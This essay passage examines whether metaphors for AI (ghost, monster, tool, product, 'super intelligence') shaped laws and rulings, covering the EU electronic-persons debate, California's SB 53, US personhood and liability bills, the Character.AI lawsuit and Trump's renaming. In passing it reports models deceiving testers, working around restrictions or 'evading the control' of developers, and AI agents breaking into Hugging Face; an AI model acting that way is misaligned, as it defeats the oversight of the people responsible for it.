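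The closest test of the ghost metaphor is the FrameWorks Institute's work on the word "echo". Telling people that AI echoes society's biases raised their agreement that biased AI causes harm by under 2 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. Adding that powerful people control the technology raised agreement by 6.5 percent. The institute also warns that listeners who hear "echo" as one person's bias may blame individual programmers. If the ghost metaphor works the same way, a speaker who uses it would also need to name the company that trained the model.

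## Do the words change hearings and laws?

A striking metaphor and a new law in the same year are not enough to show that the metaphor produced the law. A speech that compares AI to a monster may come a month before a vote and have no effect on the result. A scandal, a lobbying campaign, a party's position or a neighbouring state's statute could explain the same clause.

Good evidence that a metaphor shaped a clause in a law would show that people used the metaphor before the clause appeared, and that the clause follows better from that metaphor than from others. A rule that companies must publish their safety tests proves little, since anyone who thinks of AI as a monster, an alien or a faulty appliance could want it. Drafts or committee papers would also show the people who wrote the clause reasoning from the metaphor. The best evidence would include a comparison, such as a similar legislature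 that did not use the metaphor and chose differently. No AI law has all of this evidence, but some come closer than others.

### What lawmakers respond to

The closest thing to a controlled test on lawmakers is an experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University. In late 2021, working with a non-partisan think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, sending each one of six messages chosen at random. Some messages told a story, for instance about competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control message only described the think tank.

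They then counted the legislators who clicked on the material, or signed up for or attended a webinar on AI. Stories raised this engagement by 30 percent compared with the control message, and expert information did about as well. The increase is relative, so if 10 legislators in 100 had responded to the control message, about 13 would have responded to a story. Messages about economic competition worked as well as messages about ethics in both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law responded more than others.

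Clicking on a link is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. The stories also described real people and events, so they contained facts that a metaphor does not. The experiment supports only the conclusion that a story can get a busy legislator to start reading about AI.

Congressional hearings are less clear evidence, but they show that metaphors and policies are only loosely connected. At the hearing in May 2023 where Altman called GPT-4 a tool and asked for licences, Senator Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Two years later Congress had created no such licence, and Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He still called AI a tool, even though he had reversed his policy position.

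### Electronic persons

The most famous case of a monster in a legislative text is the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a February 2017 resolution in which members asked the European Commission to propose legislation. It opened with references to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, Prague's golem and Čapek's robot. Much further down, members also asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". In SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a legal comment from the same month, the writer was unsure whether the 19th or the 21st century had inspired the legislator.

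The opening is less alarming than its reputation suggests. Members mentioned the stories only to show that people have long "fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines", and in one of them Pygmalion's statue comes to life, marries him and harms nobody. The idea of electronic personhood doesn't follow from *Frankenstein* either, because the book's usual lesson is that a maker is responsible for what he has made, whereas an electronic person would be responsible for its own actions.

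The clause came from doubts about the tool metaphor and had little to do with Frankenstein. Later, in the part about liability, members wrote that growing autonomy makes it harder to regard robots as "simple tools" in someone else's hands. They started from the existing rules, which cover harm that a victim can trace to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learns from its own experience might do something nobody could have foreseen, and its victim might then have no one to sue. If such a robot is no longer a tool, perhaps the law needs a new category for it.

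Electronic personhood was only the last of six ideas Parliament asked the Commission to study. The others were more ordinary and mostly came from car insurance: compulsory cover, a compensation fund for uninsured damage, limited liability for those who paid into the fund, a choice between one fund and several, and a public register linking each robot to its fund.

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the Université d'Artois, analysed the draft in a study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. The study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), quotes the draft at length, so readers can see what changed before the vote.

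| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | A status "with specific rights and obligations" | A status "in the long run", with no mention of rights |
| New liability rules | How a machine can be partly or entirely responsible | How to clarify the liability of "various actors" |
| Effect of a robot's autonomy | More autonomy means less responsibility for other parties | More autonomy means more responsibility for the robot's trainer |
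| Asimov's laws | Directed at designers and operators until robots become self-aware, if ever | Directed at designers and operators, with no mention of self-awareness |

In the third row, members kept the same fact about robots but drew the opposite conclusion from it. The reference to Frankenstein's monster stayed at the start of the text throughout. If that reference had determined the clauses, one would expect them to have changed only when it did.

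Nevejans had recommended some of these changes, though others also had months to press for them. She thought that supporters of robot personhood had "a fanciful vision of the robot, inspired by science-fiction novels and cinema", but her legal argument was more careful. She argued that a company can be a person in law because people act on its behalf. If a human also acts for the robot, making the robot a person adds nothing, and if nobody does, a machine without a will of its own cannot take part in legal life. She also asked what rights would follow, imagining a farm robot demanding leave and a care robot demanding a salary. She thought insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would pay victims more reliably.

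Her own study contains some science fiction. She warned that conscious robots might destroy humanity, and wanted strict regulation of research meant to produce them. She also wanted the law to avoid the term "smart robot" because, she argued, the golem and its later retellings had taught Europeans to fear intelligent creations. In Japan, by contrast, children had grown up with Astro Boy, a friendly manga robot, and South Korea had an act of parliament to promote "intelligent robots". Comparing countries in this way could show a story influencing a law. But South Korea also has large electronics companies with good reason to want such an act, and they might have got one regardless of the country's folklore.

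When the Commission began drafting its first AI strategy, Nevejans organised an open letter. She told the colleagues she asked to sign that the strategy might include legal personality for robots (Nevejans, 2018, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*). More than 150 experts signed. According to Euronews (2018), they called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and wrote that Parliament's view of robots was "distorted by Science-Fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". They argued that a status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, including dignity and pay, and so conflict with the EU's charter of rights.

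Gizmodo collected reactions to the letter from people who had not signed it. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist, agreed with its conclusion. She said that cats also make autonomous decisions but nobody holds them legally responsible, and that personhood would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. The sociologist James Hughes called the argument about human rights circular because it assumed that only humans could have rights. He agreed that current robots had no moral standing but did not want the law to rule out moral standing for future ones.

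The complaint about science fiction was partly fair, because Parliament had begun with Frankenstein. But the personhood clause also has an obvious precedent in the limited company, which is a person in law although nobody thinks it is alive. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who led the work on the report, said she had wanted to start a discussion about liability and had not meant that personhood was the best answer.

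The European Commission left electronic persons out of the AI strategy it published in April 2018. The following year its expert group on liability, the New Technologies Formation, concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality. The group's main reason was that a robot could pay damages only if somebody gave it funds, and those funds would then cap what victims could recover. In the group's example, a fully autonomous car is liable for its own accidents. If the car's insurance runs out, victims will make claims against whoever benefited from the car, and the courts will again have to decide which people should be liable.

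The experts kept one comparison between machines and people. A hospital that employs a surgeon is generally liable for the surgeon's mistakes. They argued that it would be inconsistent to leave a patient without compensation when a surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen, and that the law could often fill such gaps by treating the robot like an employee. So comparing a machine to a person need not free anyone from liability. The effect depends on the kind of person, and an employee has an employer who can be held liable.

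By October 2020 the European Parliament had changed its mind as well. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Members compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car and suggested that "automated decision-making" might be a less ambiguous term than "AI". They also warned against unjustified fears, this time without mentioning Frankenstein.

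They also asked the Commission to bring digital technology into the EU's product liability law, which dated from 1985. The EU did this in a directive adopted in 2024, seven years after the resolution. The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. An injured person has to prove the damage, a defect and the link between them, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

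### Sacks against Anthropic

Clark published his speech about the creature in the dark on 13 October 2025. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

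The administration was trying to override the states' AI laws at the time. In May 2025 the House of Representatives had passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *AI 147 Flash Forward*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, described the order as an attempt to impose as much of a moratorium as the administration could, and one that might amount to little.

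The dates don't suggest that Clark's creature metaphor played a large role. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the most important state law on advanced AI, on 29 September, a few days before Clark spoke in Berkeley. Anthropic had endorsed the bill earlier that month. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by states in 2025, and many dealt with issues such as deepfakes and government use of AI, which lawmakers can address without thinking of AI as a monster. The federal attempt to block state AI laws was also months old by October. Clark's speech gave Sacks something to attack, but both sides had already chosen their policies.

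The charge that AI companies use frightening language out of self-interest deserves more serious consideration than the charge that such language caused the laws. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) is central to how companies ask for investment. Creature language could work in the same way, since a product that may be coming to life also sounds very valuable. Regulation can help a company too. Anthropic first published its own safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring every large developer to publish one would cost Anthropic little and its less prepared rivals more.

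There is also evidence against this. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which include Anthropic but not the startups Sacks was defending, as Dario Amodei pointed out in a statement a week later. Opposing a White House that buys AI and controls chip exports is also an unlikely way to seek commercial advantage. People inside the company seem to believe what they say. Sinha mentions Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned very publicly in 2026 and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Someone who gives up a job to say this is unlikely to be trying to raise the company's share price.

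Both explanations can be true. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because they sold it illegally. Anthropic may be both Baptist and bootlegger. So neither Clark's sincerity nor a commercial benefit to his employer shows whether his proposals are good. It makes more sense to ask whom each rule burdens and whether it would have caught anything dangerous.

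SB 53 contains something close to the monster story, with the idea of escape but no creature. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, if that could materially contribute to mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage. The drafting record points to more ordinary comparisons, however. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, drew on a report by an expert panel that Newsom had convened, and the panel looked for lessons in the history of the tobacco industry, energy companies and the early internet. Tobacco and oil companies had kept known dangers from the public, and that comparison leads directly to disclosure, which is most of what SB 53 requires.

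Without the fear of runaway machines, the panel and the legislature might not have thought of loss of control as a risk worth defining. But researchers had also been reporting experiments in which models deceived their testers or worked around restrictions, and a legislator could have taken the idea from those experiments alone.

### Persons and products

Several American states have written into law that AI is not a person. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. AI was probably not the main target, so these laws may not be victories for the tool metaphor. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah's covers bodies of water, land and plants. Campaigners elsewhere had been winning legal rights for rivers and lakes, and conservative legislators who wanted to prevent that at home added AI to the list of things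 they were already excluding.

A bill that Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in Ohio in September 2025 is much more clearly about AI. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers. The ban on serving as company officers has a clearer practical purpose than the ban on marriage. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, hand its decisions to software through the operating agreement and then withdraw, leaving the software in effective control of a legal person.

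Claggett's bill also makes the owner or user of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes, and allows suits against developers under the ordinary principles of product liability when a defect is to blame. One would expect this division from the tool metaphor, which places responsibility first on the person using the tool. Similarly, in the experiment on the AI painter, people who read about AI as a tool put more of the responsibility on the artist who used it.

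In the US Senate, Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed nearly the reverse at the end of the same month. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design or for failing to warn of dangers. A business that deploys someone else's system would take on the developer's liability only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Companies could not use their terms of service to make customers give up the right to sue.

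Claggett and the two senators all treat AI as an object, but the Ohio bill starts with the user and the federal bill with the manufacturer. A hammer is both a tool and a product, so lawmakers who agree that AI is like a hammer still have to decide whether they are more worried about its users or its makers.

Events explain the federal bill at least as well as any metaphor does. Two weeks before the senators introduced it, parents whose children had died after long conversations with chatbots testified to a subcommittee that Hawley chairs. The idea of suing a manufacturer already existed, and the parents gave the senators a reason to use it. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

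Comparisons may influence judges more than legislators because judges have less freedom. A judge must decide a case even if the law has no category for chatbots. In the review published by the Institute for Law & AI, Maas adds a practical reason to rely on comparisons. Stretching an existing law by analogy is often easier and cheaper than reopening arguments about what the law is for.

In "Robots as Legal Metaphors" (2016), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, examined American court opinions that mention robots in disputes unrelated to robotics. Judges tend to use the word for a person who carries out instructions without will or discretion. They may insist that a juror or an official is not a robot, or call someone a robot to suggest that another person was really in charge. Calo was concerned that this picture was already out of date and that judges would apply it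 to cases about real robots.

The robot Calo describes is the perfect tool in human form. A judge who has it in mind will look for whoever gave the orders, which is sound practice with a simple program. In the case of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, the same judge would look for an order, though nobody gave one. The study is limited because an opinion contains only the reasons a judge chose to publish. A judge might decide on other grounds and add the robot comparison to make the opinion more vivid.

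In a Florida lawsuit, whether a chatbot app was treated as speech or as a product affected the ruling. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that its chatbots' words were speech protected by the First Amendment. Garcia argued that the app was a defective product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, saying she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it.

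Calling a chatbot a product is hardly a metaphor in everyday English, since a company sells it. In American law it extends the term, because product liability grew up around physical goods and courts have often treated software as a service or as information. The judge's written reasons show that the choice of category decided which claims could continue, which is stronger evidence that words affect law than any speech provides. She treated the chatbot partly as a designed object and partly as a stream of words, and asked different questions about each. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her approach in that case.

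### "Super intelligence"

In September 2026 President Trump tried to rename AI. He had posted several polls asking his Truth Social followers for a better name, and "superior intelligence" had won at least one (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would now say "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He called the new term "much more accurate" and hoped other countries would adopt it (RTL Today, 2026, *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*).

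In the same speech Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he calls a hoax. His policy was "to encourage it, not rein it in". As Walker notes, "superintelligence" already meant intelligence that surpasses human abilities. Many of the people who had made the word familiar wanted governments to restrain or forbid such intelligence, but Trump adopted the word while opposing such controls.

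His policy was also older than the name. The administration had been trying to stop state AI laws since 2025, and Walker reports that the rebranding came amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs. The new name looks like an attempt to sell a settled policy. It may not help sell it, because people who hear that AI is super may want more control over it. Trump said in December, "Sometimes it might be too super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

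By the end of September, Trump had signed an order that made the change official and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The State Department then told its staff to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but its cable exempted legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). In November, Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, found experts who thought the term was more aspirational than accurate. In early December, some federal agencies were still using "AI".

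The president's order changed the government's vocabulary but left the law as it was for now, because a president cannot amend a statute. In 2020 Congress defined AI, for the purposes of federal AI policy, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition covers both chatbots and programs that score loan applications.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took a different approach on 30 November, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI ("We need to draw a line in the sand", UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

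Trump and Burnham both describe AI as something that may soon exceed human abilities. Trump concludes that government should encourage it and Burnham that government should keep control of it, so the description cannot explain their disagreement. Burnham's wording also settles less about the law than it might seem. Nearly everybody can agree that humans should stay in control, including people who think AI is a normal technology, people who expect a monster, and the editors of Qiushi, but they disagree about who should inspect what. Business Quarter (December 2026), in "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation", reported that Burnham wanted international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

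Sinha, writing six days after Trump's UN speech, argues that language like this damages law. The name "artificial intelligence" already invites comparison with human thought, and Sinha cites Marvin Minsky's description of "intelligence" as a "suitcase word", one that covers many unrelated abilities. Sinha would prefer regulators to think of AI as a family whose members resemble one another in various ways but share no single feature. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has similarly treated privacy as a cluster of separate protections. Lawmakers who took Sinha's advice would write rules for particular harms instead of looking for one definition of AI.

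Sinha's example of "hallucination" shows how hard it is to prove that a word has derailed anything. Following the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Sinha objects that the word suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth but has briefly stopped doing so, whereas the program produces true and false sentences in the same way. Still, the word has not confused the courts much about who is to blame. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Other judges have since penalised many more lawyers for the same thing, and saying that the software hallucinated has not been much of a defence.

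The electronic-persons clause supports Sinha better. It was one item in a 68-paragraph resolution, but it drew an open letter and years of commentary, while the ideas about insurance and compensation got far less notice. Even there, the damage was mostly to the debate, since the Commission's experts dealt with personhood in a couple of pages and went on to the harder questions of who should pay and what a victim should have to prove.

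Sinha's warning matters most for definitions, because a definition decides what a law covers. If the science adviser's definition only swaps one label for another, little will change except the wording. But if it follows the ordinary meaning of superintelligence and Congress builds a law on it, the law would apply only to systems that surpass human beings. A company whose ordinary software wrongly rejected loan applicants, or whose chatbot sent voters to a polling place that did not exist, could then argue that its product was not intelligent enough to be covered.
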